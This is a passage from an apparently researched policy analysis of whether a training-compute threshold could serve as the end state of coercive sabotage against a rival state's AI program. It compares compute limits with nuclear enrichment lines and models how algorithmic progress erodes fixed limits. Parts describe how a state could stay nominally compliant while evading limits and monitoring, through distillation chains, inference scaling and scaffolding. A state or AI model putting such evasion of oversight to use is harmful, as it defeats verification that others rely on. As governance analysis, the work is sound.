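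The coercer could remove this ambiguity by naming a rule in its ultimatum, but each available rule would create another problem. Under the Commission's rule, a laboratory could use each student model as the teacher of the next, indefinitely, without the compute total ever carrying over. Aguirre's rule would prevent this, but read literally, it would make nearly any new language model a breach. Public web pages now contain a great deal of text written by AI systems, so a small model trained on them would inherit the training compute of every system whose text they included.

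The coercer also cannot list every case in advance. The Commission considers a precise and exhaustive list infeasible because methods vary and change quickly. It instead gives a general principle, that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and says that its exemptions may change. *Practical Principles* found only one earlier set of openly available guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The main attraction of a compute threshold as an end state is that a single round number is easy to announce and remember, and a longer list of rules would weaken that advantage.

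### When the penalty is a strike

A regulator can tolerate these gaps because it has time to fill them. The Commission consulted the public on its guidelines for a month in the spring of 2025 and published them in July. The duties took effect in August, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. During that year it encouraged developers to contact its staff informally while their models were still in training. If the Commission classifies a model wrongly, the developer can contest the classification and the Commission can reverse it. The developer faces at most a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can repay a fine it imposed by mistake.

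A coercer that bombs a data center by mistake can't undo the attack. It would also be deciding under pressure, since the case for attacking early rests on the fear that a rival is close to an irreversible advantage. In the example, an analyst using the Commission's count would put the project at 40% of the limit, while one using Aguirre's would conclude that the state had defied an ultimatum. The draft treaty would push toward the harsher interpretation, because it presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. A disagreement about how to count compute could then be treated as evidence of that aim.

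Ambiguity also weakens the threat. In the earlier calculation, the target complied because (p − q) × C was 70, more than the V of 50. Suppose the target can't be sure its count will match the coercer's, which raises q, the chance of punishment despite compliance, from 10% to 25%. It also suspects that the coercer will hesitate to attack over a disputed total, which lowers p, the chance of punishment for defiance, from 80% to 70%. With C still at 100, (p − q) × C falls to 45, below V, and defiance becomes the better choice. These numbers are again invented, but unclear counting tends to raise q and lower p.

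Either side could leave a margin for error. To be safe under the broader rule, the laboratory in the example would have to keep the student's official total to little more than a third of the limit, which makes compliance harder. Or the coercer could privately decide to ignore anything below three times the limit. The real limit would then be unannounced, and the target would have reason to test how far it could go, like Schelling's child wading into the water.

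Scher and colleagues avoid much of the problem by settling disputes before a run begins. Under their treaty, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must approve in writing any run above 10^22 FLOP. In another version of the draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, an international agency has 30 days to respond or ask for more time, and the run is approved if it does neither. A coercer could similarly promise to rule within a fixed period on any run the target submits, but the target would have to describe its plans, and probably the sites involved, to the state attacking it.

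## Why AI has no equivalent of the nuclear bright line

Even if a coercer and its target agreed on how to count compute, the coercer would still need to know that it would be safe if the target complied. Some nuclear limits partly provide this assurance. A state that stays below them can't make a bomb quickly, and the governments involved know roughly where the limits are. These limits are bright lines, which both sides can recognise without argument because nature, law or long practice marks them.

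### Nuclear limits set by physics and by convention

A nuclear explosion depends on a chain reaction. When an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether the reaction grows or shrinks depends on how many further splits each split causes on average. If the average is 0.99, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 1,000 rounds. If it is 1.01, the reaction grows about 20,000-fold. The critical mass is the amount of material at which the average reaches one. Governments do not set this amount, which depends on the material's purity, density and shape.

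Physics also determines which uranium can explode. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that commercial reactor fuel, usually 3 to 5% uranium-235, can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. Above about 6%, uranium can sustain a fast chain reaction, but a weapon would need an impractically large mass of it. In 1954, after studies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that fuel below 10% was useless for weapons in any quantity.

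The best-known boundary is higher, at 20%, but it is a convention that marks no physical change. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched and treats it as material that a state could use in a weapon without enriching it further. The Atomic Energy Commission knew in 1954 that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% could be used in a weapon in large enough quantities. It still allowed limited exports of uranium enriched to as much as 20%, partly because it worried that reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more.

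Seventy years after the Los Alamos studies, specialists still disagree about where the enrichment boundary belongs. Kemp and colleagues estimate that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that between several hundred and 1,000 kilograms at 19.75% could match the Hiroshima bomb. They would restrict power reactor fuel to less than 10 or 12%. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find this unconvincing and say that the limit should come from weighing the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology against the risk of proliferation. The American Nuclear Society (2024) also wrote to *Science* with concerns about Kemp and colleagues' article.

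The IAEA's "significant quantities" are conventions too. Each is roughly the amount of material at which inspectors can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The amounts are 8 kilograms of plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency warns against confusing them with critical masses. They allow for losses during manufacture, and inspectors use them to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so any change would set off a political argument over funding.

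The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) sets another, purely legal limit by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A state that first tested after that date doesn't qualify, even if it now has a large arsenal. Members that are not nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that building a weapon is a fairly clear and visible red line for these members.

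These conventions are useful to a coercer because they lie close to a physical difference. The 20% boundary may be too high by a factor of nearly two, but uranium enriched well below it can fuel power stations and can't explode. Turning that fuel into weapon material takes equipment and time. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months if it started with uranium below 20%. Both estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. A coercer that forces a rival back below 20% therefore gains months of warning. The coercer isn't completely safe, because a rival that keeps its enrichment plants can cross the boundary again, a problem that has recurred in the dispute over Iran's program.

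### Capability rises without a known step

No one has found a comparable threshold in training compute. Scaling laws are smooth, with no point that separates harmless models from dangerous ones. If each tenfold increase in compute removed 20% of a model's avoidable prediction error (an invented figure), going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would remove the same share as going from 10^24 to 10^25.

Particular abilities may still improve abruptly. But according to MIRI's critique of MAIM, developers have not been able to predict even how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. If some level of training compute does produce a dangerous jump in ability, a coercer can't know in advance which threshold is safely below it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between training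 compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

A sufficiently low limit would avoid this problem for new models. Nobody needs to fear a run of 10^18 FLOP, which the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would finish in under a second. But such a limit would forbid nearly all modern AI development, so the target would strongly resist it. Ordinary reactor fuel is useful and cannot explode, but no one can yet identify a class of AI models that is similarly useful and certain to be harmless.

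The coercer also can't ask the target to give up only the dangerous abilities, because a model's abilities tend to improve together. MIRI gives the example of a model that its developer expects to lead the field in programming, which will probably also be better than its predecessors at AI research, even if nobody was aiming for that. The NPT can protect its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy while forbidding most of them to build weapons, partly because power stations and bombs need different material. But a company could use an AI model to repair a bank's software, and an army could use the same model to look for weaknesses in a foreign military network.

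This leaves little time for warning. MIRI considers the distance between autonomous software development, an acceptable commercial use, and a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal to be extremely short. The example is hypothetical, since no one has shown that an AI model could disable an arsenal. But if a model did have that ability, the state that owned it might need no further training to use it, whereas a state with low-enriched uranium still has months of work ahead of it.

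### Models trained before the limit

A compute threshold restricts training runs, so a target can comply and keep every model it has already trained. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 50 times as much compute as a limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow. A target that owned a similar model could accept that limit and keep using the model.

In a nuclear dispute, a coercer can also demand that the state give up its stockpile, and each kilogram of plutonium shipped out leaves the state with one kilogram less. A model's weights are a computer file that can be copied, so deleting one copy doesn't show whether others exist. Many developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall those models.

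Existing models can also become more capable after the limit takes effect. Ansari describes how developers improve a finished model with "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools, store information and work through a task in many steps. Developers can also compress models to run on consumer hardware. A target could do both without starting a large training run.

A coercer might try to control how the target uses its old models. Ansari's survey rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and finds none adequate when a technically capable state is running the model, although 15 rest on technology that large companies already sell or operate. Those companies mostly want to control their customers, whereas a coercer would need to control the owner of the machines. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform that hosts it may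 survive. The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on a four-point scale on the other two.

### More computation at run time

Running a finished model is called inference. A developer can get better answers from the same model by using more compute for each answer. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can make many attempts and software can select the best. The weights don't change, so none of this counts as training compute.

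Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this is worth, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). A target that obeyed a limit of 10^25 FLOP would need about 700 times the usual inference compute to match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

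The 0.7 is very uncertain. The work that Ord draws on suggests that ten times the inference is often worth between about three and ten times the pre-training. Over that range, the result of the first example varies from 10^26 to 10^28. With many techniques, more inference also eventually stops helping, though OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are greatest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. Extra inference also reduces the number of tasks the same chips can do. If each task takes 100 times the compute, they can do only 1% as many.

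A training limit still constrains the target, because extra inference improves performance only on selected tasks. But a coercer may fear only a few tasks, and extra inference probably helps with the search for software vulnerabilities. Ord was writing in early 2025, soon after the first reasoning models appeared. In September 2026, Ansari gave a similar illustration, in which extra inference lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. That figure doesn't come from a new measurement either, so both works support the direction of the effect better than its size. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are necessary but not sufficient, even for regulation.

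Developers can also use inference to train better models. Ord explains this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go:

1. A model looks at a position and suggests moves.
2. A search program consults the model thousands of times, exploring possible replies, and so picks better moves than the model would alone.
3. The program plays 25,000 games against itself in this way.
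4. Further training teaches the model to predict the moves that the search chose, which makes its own first suggestions better.
5. The cycle begins again with the improved model.

A language-model developer could try the same thing with long reasoning instead of search. This would give a target of coercion a strong reason to use the chains of teacher and student models that the European Commission's counting rules permit, keeping each run below the limit.

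The coercer could also limit inference, but Ord warns that the limit would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track when the inference compute spent on a model exceeds its training compute by a set amount. It concedes that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because someone would have to find out what the compute was for. A target that might accept inspectors counting its training runs could well refuse to let an enemy learn what its government uses its AI models for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that monitors can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation, but that the patterns may converge, in which case monitors might no longer be able to treat the two differently.

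### A round number by convention

A compute threshold might work anyway, judging by the 20% enrichment boundary. Governments and inspectors have relied on that boundary for decades, although it has no physical basis and may well be in the wrong place. Schelling's focal points also needed only to be conspicuous, so states might come to accept a round figure such as 10^25 FLOP. Moore's point about inspection costs suggests that the figure could also become hard to change once budgets and procedures depend on it.

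A training-compute threshold could become a definite limit if everyone recognised it, but that wouldn't make it sufficient as an end state for coercion. The Yalu River could limit the Korean War without marking where danger began, but an end state must also remove the coercer's reason for attacking. If a target can threaten the coercer with models trained below 10^25 FLOP, that reason remains even if everyone recognises the number.

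A familiar convention can also lead people to overlook a danger. According to Kemp and colleagues, generations of nuclear professionals took 20% enrichment for the technical boundary between usable and unusable weapons material. Few were therefore concerned in 2018 when the American nuclear industry's lobbying organisation pushed for more than a hundred tons a year of fuel just below it. A coercer that chose 10^25 FLOP because regulators already used it could make the same mistake, since regulators use it only as a first filter.

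### The argument over autonomous AI research

Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. This has an advantage over a compute threshold because it applies directly to what they think could give one state a decisive lead.

Hendrycks had already suggested this red line when MIRI published its critique in April 2025. David Abecassis, who wrote the critique, thinks the line comes too late. Once a state has put such systems to work, its rivals may have almost no time to notice and respond. He also expects the state to approach the line gradually, with each new model speeding up human researchers a little more and no single improvement being an obvious breach. Wildeford and Delaney make the same complaint, adding that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear strike.

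Abecassis also doubts that outsiders could see the line being crossed. Even developers can't fully foresee what their models will be able to do after further training or with better scaffolding, and a foreign government has to judge this from a distance. MAIM's proponents hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but the argument is circular because the coercer needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would put the line much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers.

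In their reply that September, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have autonomous research taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They add that if the line proved too late, inspections could help states commit to earlier ones. They don't identify the projections. No one has yet observed fully autonomous AI research on this scale, so neither side's view of the timing deserves much confidence. The objection about gradual progress seems harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja's definition excludes research in which AI only assists people, so a state could leave a few researchers nominally in charge and claim that it had never crossed the line.

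Hendrycks and Khoja argue more broadly that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Many laws also use deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague. They want states to clarify their red lines through continuing talks, and to use early, limited sabotage as a signal if talks fail. The power grid example shows that a threat can exist without a precise line, but it is weak evidence that such a threat deters, since rivals have many other reasons not to attack the grid.

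### Whether ambiguity can help an end state

A state that doesn't know how large a cyberattack must be to provoke the United States can avoid the danger by not attacking the grid, and it gives up little by holding back. Ambiguity can even strengthen deterrence, because a cautious state will avoid any attack that might provoke a response. A target already under attack, however, can't protect itself by doing nothing. It has to make a concession, and if the end state is vague, it can't know how large the concession must be.

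The target could shut down its whole AI program to be safe, but that would be a much greater sacrifice and would give it more reason to resist. Or it could scale back the program a little at a time and see whether the attacks ease. The coercer could help by pausing its attacks after each useful step, much as Hendrycks and Khoja would use early sabotage to signal that a rival had gone too far. But the target would be weakening itself without knowing how much more the coercer wanted, and a pause could also mean that the coercer was running short of weapons or reconsidering its plans.

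Some ambiguity could still be useful at the end of a conflict. A loosely worded agreement might let the target's government tell its public that it had only postponed some projects, and let the coercer accept a partial halt without admitting that it had lowered its demands. This works if the coercer already wants to stop and needs a way to do so, but not if it still fears what the target will do next.

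The coercer could also state exactly what would end the attacks but leave open how it would respond to a small breach later. The target would then know how to end the attacks and have a reason to stay well below the limit afterwards. But a minor or mistaken breach might restart the attacks, which makes the coercer's promise less final.

### What the coercer would still fear

Suppose the target fully complies with a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The chips it used for larger training runs can then run its existing models, so the ban on large runs would increase the computing power available for inference. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could generate about 20 million tokens per second from a model with 100 billion parameters, since each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The real number would probably be much lower, because chips usually spend more time waiting for data when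 they generate text than when they train.

The target could use that computing power for AI research. Models trained before the limit might design and run small experiments without human involvement, each using no more than 10^25 FLOP. The target would then have met the declared end state while crossing the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. If its existing models aren't good enough for this work, the limit gives the coercer valuable time. If they are, or if better scaffolding makes them so, they could discover methods that get more capability out of each permitted run.

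The coercer could stop before it is perfectly safe if it decides that further attacks would be worse than the remaining danger, a comparison similar to the one Cosgrove and Read recommend for enrichment limits. But a state that attacked because it feared permanent domination would tolerate very little remaining danger, and it couldn't tell how much there was from the size of the target's training runs. It would have to either leave the target with its best models and the chips to run them, or attack again after the target had done everything it asked.

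## How algorithmic progress erodes a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold that is low enough on the day the attacks stop may be too high a few years later. Scher and colleagues compare the limits in their draft treaty to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton test releases the same energy in any year, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. It is therefore hard to set a durable compute threshold, meaning one that the coercer will not need to tighten later.

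### Effective compute and the speed of erosion

Analysts describe this progress in terms of effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given capability since some reference date. If the gain is threefold, a run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the reference date. The usual name, algorithmic progress, is slightly misleading because these methods include better training data as well as better algorithms.

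Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a model that once took D FLOP to train takes only D / g^t. A threshold T must therefore fall to

T / g^t

to keep forbidding what it forbade at the start. If the coercer leaves T unchanged, a permitted run will match the old D-FLOP run once D / g^t = T, which happens after

t = ln(D / T) / ln g years.

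The draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If a coercer fears what a run of 10^26 FLOP could achieve when the limit takes effect, D / T is 100. The table shows how long the limit protects the coercer at four rates of progress, and how low the limit would have to be after three years to forbid the same capabilities as at the start.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Years until a 10^24 run matches the earlier 10^26 run | Limit needed after three years |
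|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP |

A lower starting limit lasts longer, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the margin. Each further tenfold cut adds about two years if g is 3, but less than seven months if g is 60.

A fixed limit still slows the target down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithmic progress also triples effective compute each year (g = 3), a developer that follows this trend increases its effective compute 15-fold a year, while one held at the limit increases it threefold. After two years, the increases are 225-fold and ninefold.

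### Where the estimates come from

Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the score researchers choose as the target. If the score is easy, better algorithms seem to matter little, because early models could have reached it just by using more compute, whereas if it is hard, algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

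The figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper starts with a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, then lets each parameter and each piece of data count for more in later years. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall per year.

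This estimate covers only pre-training and ends before developers began training models to reason at length. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since acknowledged in Epoch AI's overview that this assumption is false, and that correcting for it could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to cover newer models. Models now reach the top scores on most benchmarks within a few years or even months, so the researchers built a statistical scale that combines many benchmarks. They then described each model's capability as

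capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from models in the same family, calculated b for the rest, and measured how fast b rose. As an invented example, suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and better methods add 8 points a year at constant compute. A year of progress is then worth 10^0.8, or about six times the compute.

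The central estimate was also about sixfold a year, but the 95% intervals for different model families ranged from 2-fold to 50-fold. The value of k was based on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Two other methods in the same work gave estimates of about 10-fold and 20-fold.

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty. Scher chose several scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the minimum compute fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold.

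Rates estimated from individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. One of the highest involved xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to reach a score that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less. The gap reflected Grok 3's inefficiency rather than a week of algorithmic progress. A reader suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and one of the Llama models. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

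The reader also objected that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with compute at run time. When asked for a forecast, the reader still expected the compute needed to reach one high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, but warned that such figures overstate real progress. Scher's best guess in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

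Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models and found that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four earlier estimates and notes that the rate of pre-training progress is close to the rate at which the cost of running a model has fallen, excluding the effect of falling hardware prices. Ho, however, now puts total progress, including post-training, at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives only a range, from 3-fold to 60-fold.

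The lower figures mostly describe pre-training or improvements shared by the whole industry, while the higher ones also include post-training, better data and small models that learned from large ones. The studies are also not fully independent, since Ho led two of them and wrote Epoch AI's overview, and Scher relied on Epoch AI's compute figures. A rate of several-fold a year seems well supported, but a coercer could not responsibly base a limit on any single number.

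### Which rate applies to a target under a limit

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's capability. It tends to be fast, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the first model's outputs. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models when compute stays constant.

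Mertens and colleagues found that training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance among the most capable models. But the least compute a major developer needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold over about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Their data end in March 2025 and mostly concern a single benchmark of exam questions, so they may miss later gains from reasoning.

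The slower rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier seems more relevant to a coercer that fears superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. Epoch AI notes that training a small model on a larger one's outputs reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not take developers beyond the best model they can learn from. The fastest estimates of progress therefore apply mainly to capabilities that the target's older models may already have.

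This reassurance depends on what the coercer does. If its own companies keep training larger models and selling access to them, the target can learn from those models and catch up with each new one. To prevent this, the coercer would have to keep its best models away from the target, which becomes harder as more customers use them.

The coercer also has to account for the target's best laboratory, which may be far more efficient than the average. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range were about 41 times more compute-efficient than models near the bottom. If efficiency triples each year, a 41-fold gap equals more than three years of progress. A coercer that lowered its limit in line with the industry average could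 easily act too late to constrain an unusually efficient laboratory.

### Whether the limit would slow research

The erosion formula treats g as a constant, but a limit on compute might reduce g. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular innovations to see how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The main exception was the move from the LSTM, an older type of network for text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach.

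Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to training runs of about 10^22 FLOP and estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the Transformer and from a later change in how developers balance a model's size against its training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. If much of the measured progress came from using a few methods at ever larger scale, a compute limit would prevent some of it. Gundlach and colleagues expect that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

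A limit could also make new methods harder to find. A method that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable in small ones. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most innovations would never have happened without cheaper compute, because researchers found them by trial and error. The commenter gives no measurements, but a laboratory that can't test an idea is less likely to adopt it.

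A limit of 10^24 FLOP would still leave a lot of room for trial and error. It is nearly 80 times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate, so laboratories would keep the benefits of the Transformer. The limit also applies to each run separately, so the cluster of 10,000 H100 chips from the earlier examples could complete more than 120 runs of almost 10^24 FLOP in a year.

The evidence for a slowdown is also weak. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so they extrapolate over several orders of magnitude, and they did not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, since models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Barnett adds that models able to automate AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.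 A limit would probably reduce g somewhat, but it would be risky for a coercer to rely on that.

### A fixed limit or a falling one

If the coercer keeps the limit at 10^24 FLOP permanently, the target knows exactly what it has to do. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, after about four years the target could stay within the limit and still train the kind of model the coercer had fought to prevent. The coercer would then have a reason to attack a target that had kept its word. Both sides could foresee this from the start, which would make the coercer's original promise to stop less believable.

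Lowering the limit protects the coercer but leaves the target with no clear end to the demands. Barnett writes that the threshold "must be lowered" if it becomes possible to train dangerous models below it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^22 after four years and about 10^20 after eight. Each reduction would forbid training that the coercer had accepted. A target that expects these reductions has more reason to defy the first demand, because they raise q, the chance of punishment despite compliance.

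The two sides would also struggle to agree on how much to lower the limit each time. After three years, a limit based on threefold annual progress would be 8,000 times higher than one based on 60-fold annual progress. The coercer would want to use the highest published rate and the target the lowest, and both could cite serious research.

The coercer could try to avoid these disputes by stating the limit in effective compute, for example as 10^24 FLOP with the methods of October 2026. The limit on actual FLOP would then fall automatically as methods improved. But someone would have to measure the efficiency of every large run, and the result would depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models of one modern design. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve at all against ordinary Transformers,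 because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two. A limit in effective compute would therefore be durable in principle but much less definite than one in FLOP.

### A schedule agreed in advance

The coercer and the target could agree at the start that the limit will fall by a factor of s each year. The coercer's margin then shrinks by a factor of g / s each year instead of g, and lasts for

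ln(D / T) / ln(g / s) years.

With s = 3 and the hundredfold margin from the earlier example, the margin never shrinks if algorithmic progress is exactly threefold a year. It lasts 6.6 years if progress is sixfold a year, 2.8 years if it is 16-fold and 1.5 years if it is 60-fold. If progress is only twofold, the limit falls faster than the coercer needs, and the target gives up more than it had to.

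A schedule helps keep the demand bounded, but the total sacrifice is large. After a little over eight years of threefold cuts, the limit would be 10^20 FLOP, which the 10,000-chip cluster would reach in about 25 seconds. The target would in effect be agreeing to wind down its training of new models. Its V, the value of what it gives up, would be much higher than under a fixed limit.

A schedule for lowering the threshold also can't allow for sudden breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual rate. After such a discovery, the target would have no obligation to accept an unscheduled reduction in the threshold.

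### Review by a joint body

The draft treaty lets a joint body revise the limits, with no set schedule. The body's technical staff would monitor permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would give them some evidence of how fast methods were improving. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first two members, would each have a veto. This process is quick enough to keep up with algorithmic progress, because even at 60-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of only about 1.4 in 30 days.

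The arrangement is designed for two powers that both want to prevent superintelligence. A veto over lowering the threshold matters far more between a coercer and its target. A target with a veto can block every reduction, so the coercer has to accept the erosion or threaten new attacks. Without one, the target has agreed to an end state that its attacker can change. An outside arbiter could decide instead, but a coercer that believes its survival is at stake would be unlikely to accept an unfavourable ruling.

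Joint review can still improve on unilateral revision by giving the target advance notice, access to the evidence, and a chance to argue that a smaller reduction would be enough. The target would know the process by which the limit might change, but not how far it would eventually fall.

### Banning some algorithmic research

Scher and colleagues would also try to reduce g, the rate of algorithmic progress, directly. They expect their treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, and no practical limit on training could keep up.

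MIRI's draft agreement restricts research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or dramatically reduce the compute needed to train them. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that spread a run across many unmonitored sites. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and MIRI expects inspectors to flag any algorithm developed after the agreement began.

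Of the available remedies, a research ban would do the most to make the threshold last. If the ban worked, g would stay close to 1 and the limit could remain at 10^24 FLOP. Compute would also become a better guide to capability, as MIRI points out, because differences in methods would matter less.

It would also turn a demand about large training runs into a demand about what scientists may study. Such a rule is much harder to define than a limit on FLOP, because words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" need interpretation. An engineer who improves a company's training data might be doing ordinary product work or forbidden research. Under the draft, an international office would decide borderline cases and could change the categories.

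Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, but expects them to be hard to enforce and verify. Governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, but the researchers might move to countries that don't cooperate. A state might also refuse to open its classified programs to inspectors even if it was doing nothing forbidden. Scher and colleagues say only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, so rivals might notice if leading researchers disappeared into a secret project. That advantage would shrink if AI systems could do the research themselves.

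The draft treaty binds the United States and China equally, but a coercer might try to impose the ban on the target alone. In that case g would fall much less, because methods spread. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues measured was shared across developers. If the coercer's own laboratories kept publishing their discoveries, the target could use them to make its permitted runs more powerful without doing any forbidden research. The coercer would have to restrict its own researchers too, or keep their work secret and hope that the target couldn't steal it. An approved list could stop the target from using new methods from any source in declared runs, but only if someone the coercer trusted could read the target's training code.

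### Falling costs and new rivals

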